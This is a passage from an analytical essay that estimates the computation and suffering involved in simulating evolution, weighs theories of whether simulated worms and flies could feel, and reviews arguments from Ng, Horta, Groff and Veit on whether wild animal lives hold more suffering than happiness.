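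Dividing by the average lifespan gives the number of lives. Drescher puts the average at about 10^4 seconds, or 2 hours and 47 minutes, which implies about 10^34 lives. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. Drescher's figure falls within that range, but this is a weak check because the range spans a factor of ten billion. If Baum's creatures include bacteria, the lower end is too low, because more than 10^30 bacteria are alive today.

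The average lifespan of 10^4 seconds seems too short. Drescher explains it by saying that most of each female's 200 or so young die before maturity. In a stable population, two survive on average to replace their parents. At an average of 10^4 seconds each, all 200 lives add up to about 23 days. Two survivors that lived for 12 days each would account for that whole total, even if their 198 siblings died at hatching. The figure is just possible for nematodes that mature in about three days, provided that nearly all their young die within hours, but many insects need more than 12 days to grow up.

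Suppose instead that the 198 live for one day on average and the two survivors for 30 days. The total is 258 days, and the average is about 1.3 days, or 110,000 seconds. The number of lives falls to about 10^33. Other averages give these totals:

| Average lifespan | Lives in one run |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 47 minutes | 10^34 |
| 1 day | 10^33 |
| 1 week | 2 × 10^32 |
| 1 month | 4 × 10^31 |

Animals that produce many thousands of young would lower the average again, as would counting embryos that die in the egg. A figure between 10^32 and 10^34 seems reasonable.

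The lifespan affects only the number of births and deaths. The organism-seconds and the FLOP required stay the same, because they depend on how many animals are alive and how long the simulation runs. The difference between 10^32 and 10^34 deaths matters if most of the suffering in a short life comes at its end, but not if it is spread over the whole life.

The choice of which animals to include makes a bigger difference. Counting only insects would replace Drescher's 10^22 with Shulman and Bostrom's 10^19 and reduce the organism-seconds by a factor of a thousand. Both totals also assume that the population has stayed the same for 500 million years. Cotra thought the number of animals with tiny nervous systems had probably stayed roughly constant, but there is no count of the worms on the Cambrian seabed to check this against.

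Drescher's million runs would contain about 10^44 organism-seconds, roughly as much as 500 trillion years of life on Earth at its present scale. If the simulated organisms could suffer as the originals did, the million runs together would meet Baumann's definition of an s-risk, though a single run would not.

### Bodies and surroundings

All these estimates cover only the computation needed to simulate neurons. Sempere objects that neurons fire in response to something, so a simulation also has to include the world that the animal senses. A program that plays the board game Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Simulating legs, jaws and digestion would also take computation.

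It is unclear how much computation simulating the environment would add. Sempere mentions two reference points: the video game *Minecraft*, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, and simulations of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the game and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere. Either would add less than a hundred-billionth to Cotra's total.

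That comparison understates the computation needed for the environment, though. The *Minecraft* figure covers one world shown to one player, and an atmospheric model doesn't simulate soil. If each of the 10^21 animals in Cotra's estimate needed as much computation for its surroundings as one copy of *Minecraft*, the surroundings would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, more than Drescher's estimate for all the brains. If the surroundings took no more computation than the brains in Cotra's estimate, each animal's surroundings would get at most 10,000 FLOPS, perhaps enough to update what a worm smells and touches.

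A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* replies that the environments could be fairly simple games, played for an enormously long time, so simulating them need not take up most of the computation. Shulman and Bostrom similarly suspect that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to build intelligence, but it doesn't help a scientist who wants to know what evolves on planets with oceans and ice ages, because a simple game would leave out those conditions.

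The computation required has no obvious upper limit as the simulation includes more physical detail. Drescher estimates 10^57 FLOP for a run at the level of molecules, which would take her Sun-powered computer about 30 million years. A blogger known as Meandering Moose got 10^60 by allowing one operation per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplying by a million for everything else. Ahuja and Schmidt call the million arbitrary and consider one operation per atom far too few, since atoms affect one another. Simulations at this level would be out of reach for any civilization with a single star, or at least require too much computation to repeat.

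### Failed planets

The estimates also cover only one planet and assume that intelligence evolves on it. Someone who reran evolution to obtain intelligent beings might have to simulate many planets before one succeeded. We can't simply infer this number from Earth's history, because every civilization finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rare intelligence is. This is called an observation selection effect.

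Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 percent chance if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. The two effects cancel, so the odds are even.

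Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes it very unlikely that intelligence is extremely rare, because far more beings like us would exist if it were common. Rerunning evolution would then require simulating few planets where intelligence fails to evolve. But this result holds almost regardless of what biologists discover. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Many people would take this implication as a reason to reject the assumption.

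Under the self-sampling assumption, evidence such as the intelligence of octopuses and crows counts for more. In slides published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman lists three possibilities that this evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from crows to humans may be hard, or the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses may have had an unusually promising nervous system. A simulation could avoid the last problem by starting with a copy of that ancestor, if anyone could reconstruct it.

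If intelligence required "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the timing on Earth also suggests that there were probably only a few. On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gaps between them. Earth may stay habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all, and intelligence appeared with about 1.1 billion left. With n hard steps, the chance of finishing in the first 80 percent of the period is 0.8^n, which is 21 percent for seven steps and about 1 percent for 20.

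The argument limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so success could still be extremely rare. This requires less computation than it might seem, because a simulated planet can keep running past the point when a real one would lose its sun. The chance of completing n hard steps rises with the nth power of the time available, as long as that chance is small. Suppose there are six hard steps and intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^20. An operator could run 10^20 planets, or run one planet for about 2,000 times as long, since 2,000^6 is roughly 10^20. Erdil used a similar advantage of long runs over parallel ones to conclude that selection effects should raise Cotra's figure by at most six orders of magnitude. He also argued that no increase is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years.

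A longer run still contains 2,000 times as many animals, if animals exist throughout it. The amount of extra suffering therefore depends on when the hard steps occur. If the rare event was the origin of complex cells, the failed planets and long delays would contain only microbes, and a simulator could skip them by starting with animals. But if the rare event came after crows and octopuses evolved, every failed planet would be full of animals for hundreds of millions of years.

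## How detailed must a simulated organism be before it could feel anything?

The answer depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Some theories imply that a fairly small artificial network could feel if it had the right organisation, while others imply that no simulation on an ordinary computer could, even one that modelled every molecule. The most complete simulations of real animals so far are of worms and flies. They reproduce some reflexes and simple movements but leave out most of the chemistry that makes an animal hungry, sleepy or alarmed.

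### A ladder of detail

A program can represent a frog as one unit in a count of frogs, as an enormous collection of molecules, or as something in between. The main levels, from the least detailed to the most, are:

| Level | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Population equations | Numbers of each species, birth rates and death rates | Every individual |
| Rule-following individuals | Each animal's position, age and energy, and which others it meets | The process by which the animal decides what to do |
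| Small learned networks | A link from senses to actions that evolution or learning can change | The real nervous system, since the units match no particular cells |
| Spiking neurons | The wiring of a nervous system and the timing of its pulses | The shape and chemistry of each cell |
| Biophysical neurons | Electric currents through each cell's membrane and along its branches | Most of the chemistry inside and between cells |
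| Molecules | Proteins, hormones and the reactions that keep a cell alive | Most quantum effects, and the actual matter |

Tierra's and Avida's organisms are closest to rule-following individuals, while Polyworld's have small learned networks.

The largest fly simulations use spiking neurons. A neuron sends a pulse, or spike, when its voltage rises far enough. In the network that Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built from a fly's wiring, two changing numbers describe each neuron: its voltage v and its current input g. With time in milliseconds and voltage in thousandths of a volt, the rule is:

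20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g

Without input, the voltage settles at −52. When it passes −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. A pulse from another neuron adds 0.275 to g for each synapse it passes through, or subtracts the same amount if the sender is inhibitory. This added input shrinks by about two-thirds every 5 milliseconds. With these values, a single pulse has to arrive through about 162 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. The model includes no other details about the cell.

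A simulated mind can be more detailed without being larger or cleverer. One program could simulate every ion channel in a worm with 300 neurons, while another could use crude units to build a network bigger than a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore rates brain models separately on how finely they represent neurons, how many neurons they include, whether connections change with experience, and whether chemicals such as dopamine adjust the network.

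They also distinguish simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that it had none. Most writers call both kinds of model simulations, but the difference matters for sentience because a program can act like a frog without containing anything that works like a frog's brain.

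### What the theories require

Functionalists define pain as whatever state is caused by damage and makes the animal withdraw, learn and seek relief. Elamrani (2025) notes in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* that on this view very different physical systems, including electronic computers, could be in the same mental state.

Global workspace theory requires many specialised subsystems and a way for the most important information to reach all of them, but it does not require spikes or ion channels. A small learned network could have this organisation, so the theory allows that such a network could be conscious. If Tomasik is right that the robot he describes is marginally sentient, even written rules would be enough. But a workspace would evolve only if it helped organisms to reproduce, and Polyworld's networks are probably too simple to have one. For an organism to be sentient,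 the shared information would also have to include something like pain or pleasure.

Two other theories that Elamrani describes are more demanding. Higher-order theory links consciousness to a brain's ability to represent its own states, and attention schema theory links it to a brain's simplified model of its own attention. An artificial network could in principle have either, so these theories require the same level of detail, but far fewer simulated animals would meet their criteria.

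Some researchers who study the evolution of feeling look for an ability that appeared along with it. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose "unlimited associative learning", which lets an animal learn that a new combination of sights and smells predicts food, even if the food comes after a delay, and then build further learning on that. They attribute it to vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, such as octopuses. A simulated animal with only a small learned network could have this ability, provided that the network keeps changing while the animal lives. POET's walkers would lack it because their networks' weights stay fixed throughout each trial.

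The nematode *C. elegans* can learn to approach a smell it has met with food, but a simple association like this would not be enough to pass a test based on flexible learning. Most animals on Earth are nematodes, so if nematodes in general fail the test, most animals in a simulated rerun of life on Earth would feel nothing by that standard. The test may also be less reliable for programs than for animals. Flexible learning might come with feeling in animals because of how their brains produce it, and an engineer could produce the same learning in another way.

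According to integrated information theory, whether a simulated organism could feel anything depends on the hardware running it, not on how detailed the simulation is. The theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch have argued that a conventional computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing, because its parts don't affect one another as a brain's do. On a machine with the right physical feedback, even a small network might be conscious.

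The theory could therefore give different answers for two machines running the same fly simulation. This could already happen, because *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the fly's wiring on Loihi 2, a research chip designed for spiking neurons. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) does the same for a small worm simulation. Critics think the theory gives absurd results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a person while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid could be conscious, but many people would take that implication as a reason to reject the theory.

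Other views tie feeling to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks emotions arise as a brain predicts and regulates the state of the body it has to keep alive. If only a real metabolism counts, a simulated frog can't feel at any level of detail. A looser version might accept a simulated organism that had to maintain itself within its own world. This would probably require simulating molecules, or at least biophysical neurons that had to keep a body's chemistry in balance. Polyworld represents an organism's energy as a single number, which would hardly count as a metabolism.

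These theories mostly place the threshold either quite low on the ladder or above its highest level, and none of them singles out biophysical neurons. Extra detail still matters in practice, because someone who copies a sentient animal closely enough may copy whatever its feelings depend on without knowing what that is. In a cruder simulation, the right organisation has to evolve again.

### Is a simulated mind like a simulated storm?

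The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, objects to the idea of sentient simulations. In *Objections*, on his website HedWeb, he argues that there is no more evidence that simulated people would be conscious than that simulated hurricanes would feel wet. A weather program can predict rain without making anything wet, and in the same way a program might predict everything a frightened hare does without anything in the computer being afraid.

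Functionalists reply, in Pearce's account, that anything able to carry out the brain's computations will also have the brain's experiences. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really adds, and one that simulates a chess player really plays chess. A simulated hurricane isn't wet because wetness depends on water. The dispute is about whether pain is more like wetness or addition, and the hurricane example cannot settle that.

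David Chalmers has a more direct argument for functionalism. He imagines that while you have a headache, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. You go on complaining of the headache because the signals to your mouth stay the same. If the pain had half faded, you would be badly mistaken about your own experience even though your reasoning was working normally. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that the pain would remain. His argument supports attributing feeling to a simulation that matches a brain neuron by neuron, which might be possible with spiking or biophysical neurons, but not to a small network that merely behaves like the animal.

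Elamrani describes a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block used against functionalism. A hundred billion people each play the part of one neuron and signal to one another by radio, together reproducing the organisation of a human brain. Block thinks it implausible that the crowd as a whole has any experience. A functionalist can answer that a single neuron doesn't feel anything either, and that a brain would look just as unlikely to be conscious to someone small enough to walk around inside it.

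On HedWeb, Pearce also questions whether carbon is only one suitable material among many. Its chemistry is unusual, and small differences that don't matter in chess might matter for feeling. He allows that a sufficiently fine-grained simulation might capture them. The simulation would then need to model molecules or even finer detail, and rerunning evolution would take far more computing power.

Pearce suggests that conscious minds depend on quantum states that unify activity across the brain. A computer could calculate what these states do, but he argues that reproducing a system's inputs and outputs is not the same as reproducing how it feels. He adds that a computation lasting milliseconds would not feel the same as one lasting millennia. This would matter for simulated evolution, because an operator who simulated 500 million years in 50,000 would run every animal 10,000 times faster than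 in life. A functionalist would expect the animals to notice no difference, since their senses and memories would speed up equally.

Pearce acknowledges that many scientists doubt that quantum theory has anything to do with consciousness, and that none of his reasoning is decisive. He is right that nobody has shown that a simulated animal would feel anything, but the possibility hasn't been ruled out. An operator about to create 10^22 of these animals would need more than a lack of evidence to be confident that they wouldn't suffer.

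### Simulated worms

*C. elegans* is the easiest animal to simulate. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers first mapped their wiring in 1986, but no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, launched in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body. If something crushed this worm's tail, its neurons would receive no signal, so even a functionalist who readily attributes feelings would have little reason to think that the injury could hurt.

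*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents modWorm, a simulated worm with the complete wiring of its nervous system, which receives information about posture from the body. The worm moves forwards or backwards when researchers stimulate the relevant neurons or push it.

BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, is more detailed but less complete. It represents 136 neurons, fewer than half of the real worm's, as branching cells with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards it, and what it senses changes as it moves.

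Zanichelli and colleagues also found that no worm simulation included neuropeptides, a family of signalling chemicals. The worm has more than 300 of them, and they act over seconds to hours. They often act outside the synapses, which is one reason signals in a living worm do not always follow its wiring. If a worm has anything like hunger or distress, these chemicals probably play a large part in it.

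### Simulated flies

Researchers have mapped the brain and nerve cord of one female and one male fruit fly. Minnick and colleagues used the female's wiring to build a simulated network of 172,433 spiking neurons. They kept the neuron settings from an earlier brain model instead of adjusting them to produce the right behaviour.

The researchers first tested 15 pathways whose functions in the living fly are known, and seven passed all the criteria they had set in advance. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and a bitter taste suppressed the response. Water alone had no effect, although it makes a thirsty living fly extend its mouthparts. The simulated network leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, so it has no obvious way to become thirsty.

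Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and let it walk through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. It reached 95 percent of the sources, compared with 18 percent for a network with shuffled connections. They concluded that the fly needed its real wiring to navigate.

Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found that the network had contributed much less than this suggests. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's two sides and steered its legs. The network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the smell. Without the rule, the rebuilt fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed, the condition of the network made little difference:

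| Network in the rebuilt fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning centre removed | 24.8 |

The rebuilt fly was not an exact copy, and it reached only 22.8 sources when using its own number, compared with about 30 for the original. But Minnick and colleagues had obtained a similar result in a smaller test, and they acknowledged that this result didn't show that the wiring computes which way to turn. The number measures the balance between neurons that drive approach and those that drive avoidance. Neuroscientists call this balance "valence", but here it is calculated from spike counts and is not evidence that a smell feels good or bad to the fly.

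The simulated fly also learned to avoid a smell. While the fly foraged, the program weakened certain connections in its mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. In a living fly, dopamine neurons signal this change. At first, the simulated fly learned to avoid the smell even when the signal came without the smell, because about two-thirds of the cells involved were active whether or not a smell was present. In a real fly, only 5 to 10 percent of these cells respond to a smell.

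Minnick and colleagues then reduced the strength of one class of connections to 15 percent of its original value. The fly now learned only when the smell came together with the signal that something bad had happened, and none of the 20 trained flies reached the source. The fly did learn during its lifetime, but this falls far short of the flexible learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka have in mind. The signal also came from outside the fly's nervous system.

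Muñoz Arias simulated the wiring of a female and a male fly, with about 160,000 neurons each. The simulated flies extended their mouthparts to sugar, and their legs resisted a push. An approaching object set off an escape signal in the male but not in the female. Neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an engineered controller. Individual legs produced a stepping rhythm only when Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with simpler units that each output a firing rate. With spiking neurons, at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs showed a rhythm, so more detail did not always make the simulation more lifelike.

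Some of these failures may come from gaps in the wiring maps, which give the number of synapses between two neurons but not the strength of each connection, and leave out most of the direct electrical links between cells. Both fly models also omit neuromodulation, and the connections in Muñoz Arias's model do not change with experience.

Training a controller can hide such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the controller of a simulated body, and the resulting movement can look convincing. But Minnick and colleagues mention another experiment in which researchers connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body still walked like a fly. So lifelike walking is weak evidence that a fly's nervous system is producing it, and even weaker evidence of feeling.

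The case for sentience is stronger for the fly networks than for Polyworld's organisms because the networks copy much of the structure of an animal that may be sentient. The case is still weak because the networks lack the chemistry that changes a fly's needs, and programmers had to supply some of the most important links between sensing, valuing and acting.

### How much detail does the science need?

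Researchers can study many questions about evolution without simulating organisms in much detail. For example, simulated individuals that follow rules can show how camouflage spreads among prey. Studying how new behaviour evolves requires networks that mutation can change, but their units don't have to work like living cells. Studying nervous systems themselves, such as how new ion channels affected the first brains, requires biophysical models of neurons.

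On a functionalist theory, however, a project could create sentience with neurons much simpler than biophysical models. Someone studying the origin of tool use would need simulated animals that remember, learn from mistakes and choose between goals, even if their neurons were very simple. These abilities are close to those that global workspace theory and Ginsburg and Jablonka's account associate with consciousness.

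An operator who wants to learn a civilization's values might not need to simulate many organisms in full detail. Drescher accepts Bostrom's point that only the key observers need it. The operator might simulate a few thousand people and their ancestors closely and represent the surrounding animals statistically. Most of those animals would have no experiences, and Drescher thinks the total suffering could be no greater than in Earth's biosphere today.

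Drescher argues that statistics cannot replace the interactions between nervous systems when evolution itself is the subject. An operator who wants to know how cooperation or tool use evolves is studying those interactions, so replacing them would defeat the purpose. Her estimate therefore includes every animal at the level of neurons.

Her reply is convincing for the animals under study, but not for all the others. A researcher interested in tool use among crow-like birds needs to simulate the birds in detail, and perhaps their prey if the birds have to outwit it. But a single number that sets how much food is available could stand in for the worms in the soil. Since most of the animals in Drescher's estimate are nematodes and arthropods, replacing such animals with numbers would remove nearly all of them.

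If the operator simulated only one animal in a million in detail, a run would contain 10^32 organism-seconds of possible experience instead of 10^38. A million such runs would total 10^38, about as many as the whole history of animal life, so they would probably not be an s-risk under Baumann's definition. However, the animals simulated in detail would tend to be the most intelligent ones, and their suffering might matter more than a worm's.

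The operator would also need to know how the missing animals would have behaved. Biologists can measure a living nematode, but nobody has observed a species that has just evolved inside a computer. The program might have to simulate some of its members in full, then train a network that needs less computation to imitate them. This network would be a simulation of the animal and not an emulation, so Chalmers's argument would give no reason to think that it felt what the original did. But if it could imitate the animal only by remembering, learning and weighing up dangers in much the same way, a functionalist would have to take seriously that it might be sentient too.

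## Do most lives under natural selection contain more suffering than happiness?

In species with large broods, most lives are probably bad if the young can feel, because nearly all of them die before enjoying much. Even then, nobody knows whether suffering exceeds happiness in total. A few survivors with long, pleasant lives could outweigh many short, painful ones. All the evidence comes from real animals, and only some of it applies to simulated ones.

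### The argument from large broods

In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposed a science of animal welfare, defining welfare as enjoyment minus suffering. To work out whether wild animals' welfare is positive or negative, he looked at how many young they produce. If a population stays the same size, each mother leaves on average only one daughter that grows up to breed, however many eggs she lays. A starling lays 4 to 6 eggs in a clutch, an American lobster about 8,500 in a spawning, and an eastern oyster at least 500,000.

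Ng thought that animals that avoid starvation and get to mate probably have good lives, and that the rest probably have bad ones because they miss a major source of enjoyment and usually starve or are eaten by predators.

The philosopher Oscar Horta built on this argument in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010). He suggests that people imagine nature as a happy place because they think of adult elephants and tigers. Such animals are close to K-selection, in which parents have few young and invest heavily in each, while under r-selection parents have many young and invest little in each. Horta acknowledges that real species often mix the two strategies, but most invertebrates, fish and amphibians are nearer to r-selection. Most animals that come into existence therefore belong to species in which early death is normal.

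The size of the imbalance is easy to calculate. Suppose that a mother has 1,000 young in her lifetime, the sexes are equal in number and the population is stable. On average, two of the young survive to replace her and her mate, and 998 die early. If each early death counts as minus one, each survivor's life must be worth more than 499 to balance them. If only a tenth of those that die early were sentient, the figure would fall to about 50. In general:

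value needed per survivor = s × (b − 2) / 2

Here b is the number of young a mother has in her lifetime and s is the share of those dying early that are sentient. For a lobster that spawned only once, the value would be 4,249 if all the young were sentient.

A value of 499 sounds impossibly high, but it depends on how bad an early death is. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, the mother of 1,000 gives these results:

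| Net suffering in each early death | Happiness each survivor needs if all the young are sentient | If a tenth of those that die early are sentient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 1 day | 16 months | 7 weeks |

A frog that lives for several years could easily have 83 minutes of pleasure, but sixteen months of pleasure as intense as the pain of starving seems out of reach. The figures also assume that a minute of happiness makes up for an equally intense minute of suffering. Someone who thinks it takes ten minutes of happiness would have to multiply every figure by ten.

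An early death doesn't always mean a bad life. A tadpole might graze contentedly for three weeks before a fish swallows it in a few seconds. Ng's inference is much stronger for a hatchling that never finds food.

### Horta's cod

Horta considers the objections that many r-selected animals have such simple nervous systems that they may not be sentient, and that lives lasting only moments cannot contain much suffering. He accepts that both reduce the expected amount of suffering, but thinks the number of early deaths is large enough for his argument to hold anyway.

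His example is the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million adults each produce two million eggs in a season and that one egg in ten becomes a young fish. He also assumes that there is a one in ten chance that young cod are sentient, and that each one suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That makes 200 billion expected seconds of suffering, or about 6,300 years, every time the cod reproduce. Only females lay eggs, so the total should be about half that.

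Horta's assumptions, which he calls extremely conservative, still imply a great deal of suffering. But they don't show that suffering exceeds happiness, because he leaves out the adults. If the cod spawn once a year, a million adults live a combined million years between spawnings. To offset about 3,200 years of suffering, they would need to be only 0.3 percent as happy, on average, as the dying young are miserable.

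Less cautious assumptions reverse the result. If young cod are certainly sentient and each suffers for an hour, they suffer for a total of about 11 million years per season. To balance this, the adults' happiness would have to be 11 times as intense as the suffering of the dying young, at every moment of the year. The example therefore supports either conclusion, depending on how long the young suffer and whether they can feel.

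### The mistake in Ng's model

Ng also gave an argument that did not depend on judging what an early death is like. Feelings use energy and other resources, so selection should favour animals that get the most motivation from their feelings with the fewest resources. He assumed that pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce, and that each extra unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. From this he derived what he called the Buddhist Premise, that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment.

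The model gives each successful animal an amount of enjoyment E and each failing animal an amount of suffering S. What motivates the animal is the difference between success and failure, so selection favours making E + S as large as the resources allow. If n animals fail for every one that succeeds, the species pays for suffering n times as often as it pays for enjoyment. The cheapest arrangement combines strong pleasure with milder pain. In symbols, the resources are best divided when:

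n × E′ = S′

Here E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of resources would produce. Ng noticed that this creates a kind of fairness between species, since animals that are more likely to fail suffer less when they do. He believed this reduction in suffering would always be too small to make up for the greater number of failures.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this was a mistake. The result depends on how quickly the returns diminish. With 998 early deaths for every two survivors, n is 499, and the model gives:

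| Amount of feeling produced | One success compared with one failure | Overall balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth root of the resources | 8 times as intense | 63 times as much suffering |
| Square root of the resources | 499 times as intense | Equal |
| Three-quarters power of the resources | 124 million times as intense | 249,000 times as much enjoyment |

All three rules satisfy Ng's original assumptions. Groff and Ng found that suffering is sure to exceed enjoyment if the square of the function relating resources to feeling also has diminishing returns. They knew of no biological evidence on whether it does.

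Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic rule, feeling = ln(αC + 1), where C is the resources used and α is how effective they are. Perception seems to work similarly, since people can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one but not a 100-centimetre line from a 101-centimetre one. Under this rule, the balance depends on α multiplied by M, the average resources available per animal. For very large broods, suffering exceeds enjoyment when αM is above about 1. Groff and Ng say that enjoyment exceeds suffering below that point, but there their formula gives a negative value for the resources that failing animals use on suffering. Since that is impossible, the model implies that failing animals don't suffer at all in this range.

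On this version, the animals with the most intense experiences would also have the worst balance of happiness to suffering. If intensity grows with brain size, larger brains might make that balance worse, though Groff and Ng warn that larger brains may also need more resources to produce the same feeling.

Groff and Ng see some support for the model in nature, because in species where many young fail to survive, they tend to die quickly and so suffer only briefly. This support is weak, because hatchlings die quickly from being small, hungry and easy to catch, which would be true whatever resources it took to produce pain. The model also assumes that selection can adjust the pain of animals that fail separately from the pain of those that succeed. But a hatchling doesn't know whether it will survive, and the pain that makes a successful animal protect an injured leg may be just as strong in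 one that is about to die.

The correction removes the theoretical reason for expecting suffering to predominate, but it does not affect the brood-size argument, which rests on a judgment about what early deaths are like. Groff's announcement of the correction, *How much do wild animals suffer?* (2019), says that the paper gives reason to pause but does not show that enjoyment predominates. It adds that many people may have unknowingly relied on the 1995 result by reading authors who cited Ng.

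### Could wild lives often be good?

The philosophers Walter Veit and Heather Browning think the pessimists' claims go well beyond the evidence. In *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals* (2021), they complain that Ng's original paper contained no empirical data and hardly engaged with scientists who study animal welfare. They add that the Buddhist Premise still appears in writing about wild animals, even though Ng helped correct it. They have also argued that wild animals might have good lives overall.

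Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, explains that pleasure and pain let an animal compare its options and decide what matters most at that moment. It needs this because it constantly has to choose between feeding, resting, hiding and looking for a mate. On this view, pleasure and pain evolved together, and an animal that can suffer from hunger can also enjoy a meal. Ordinary life should then contain many small pleasures that a list of causes of death leaves out. Suffering can also lead to more happiness later, as when an animal learns to avoid a food that made it ill.

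Research may also make animals' lives look worse than they are. A review quoted by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that animal welfare science has studied negative experiences much more than positive ones.

Veit himself gives some of the best replies. He points out that anxiety might help an animal live longer without making it happier, and that a capacity for suffering could help animals reproduce even if their lives were bad on balance. He also suspects that negative feelings matter more in evolution than positive ones because they make animals avoid danger. Groff and Ng similarly argue that a loss in the wild is more likely to kill an animal than an equal gain is to save one. Selection may therefore make animals care more about losses than gains.

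An animal also has to survive to benefit from what suffering teaches it. An adult bird that gets sick from eating a beetle may benefit from that lesson for years, but a hatchling that starves on its second day never uses what it has learned. Pleasure and pain may come as a package, as Veit says, without occurring in equal amounts. His argument is therefore most convincing for animals that reach adulthood.

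Small broods and good parents don't guarantee good lives either. Animal Ethics' *Population dynamics and animal suffering* (2023) cites studies of deer, moose, sheep and birds in which the young often die at higher rates than adults. But these animals have far fewer early deaths per survivor than species with large broods. If a deer has ten young in her lifetime and two survive, each survivor's life needs only enough happiness to outweigh the suffering of four early deaths.

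Many writers still hold the pessimistic view. The philosopher Gary O'Brien (2024) assumes, without a detailed defense, that most wild animals have bad lives, and he attributes this to scarcity, the ways animals reproduce, and conflict between them. Veit and Browning seem right that nobody has the data to call wild lives terrible, though they do not claim that those lives are wonderful.

### How long do the harms last?

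Animal Charity Evaluators' *Why the Situation of Animals in the Wild Should Concern Us* lists hunger, thirst, weather, disease, injury and attacks by other animals among the causes of suffering. These differ greatly in how long they last. The durations below are rough, and they describe the harm itself, since an animal may not suffer the whole time:

| Source of harm | How long it can last | What makes the suffering hard to judge |
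|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Hours or days for a hatchling, weeks for a large adult | Hunger may fade as the animal weakens |
| Disease | Days to months | Some infections cause few symptoms until near the end |
| Parasites | Days to most of the host's life | Many hosts behave almost normally |
| Predation | Seconds for prey swallowed whole, much longer for some large animals | Fear between attacks may matter more than the attack |
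| Weather | Minutes in a flood, weeks in a drought or cold spell | Cold makes many small animals sluggish and may dull their feelings |

Predation is the most dramatic of these harms but not necessarily the worst. Veit notes that intense anger during a fight can make an animal less aware of its fear and the pain of its injuries. He also describes an animal that meets a predator every time it leaves its burrow and develops something like depression, becoming unwilling to go out for food. Such an animal might suffer for weeks even if it escapes every attack.

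The causes of suffering also overlap. A hungry hare takes more risks, such as feeding in the open, and is killed by a fox. A biologist would record the death as predation, though most of the hare's suffering may have come from hunger. Counts of what kills animals therefore give only a rough idea of what makes them suffer.

Intensity is even harder to measure. Researchers can study an animal's choices, calls and hormones, but Groff and Ng point out that much of this work only ranks experiences. An experiment might show that a hen prefers a nest to extra food, but not how many minutes of nesting would make up for an hour of hunger. Calculating whether a life is good on balance requires that kind of comparison.

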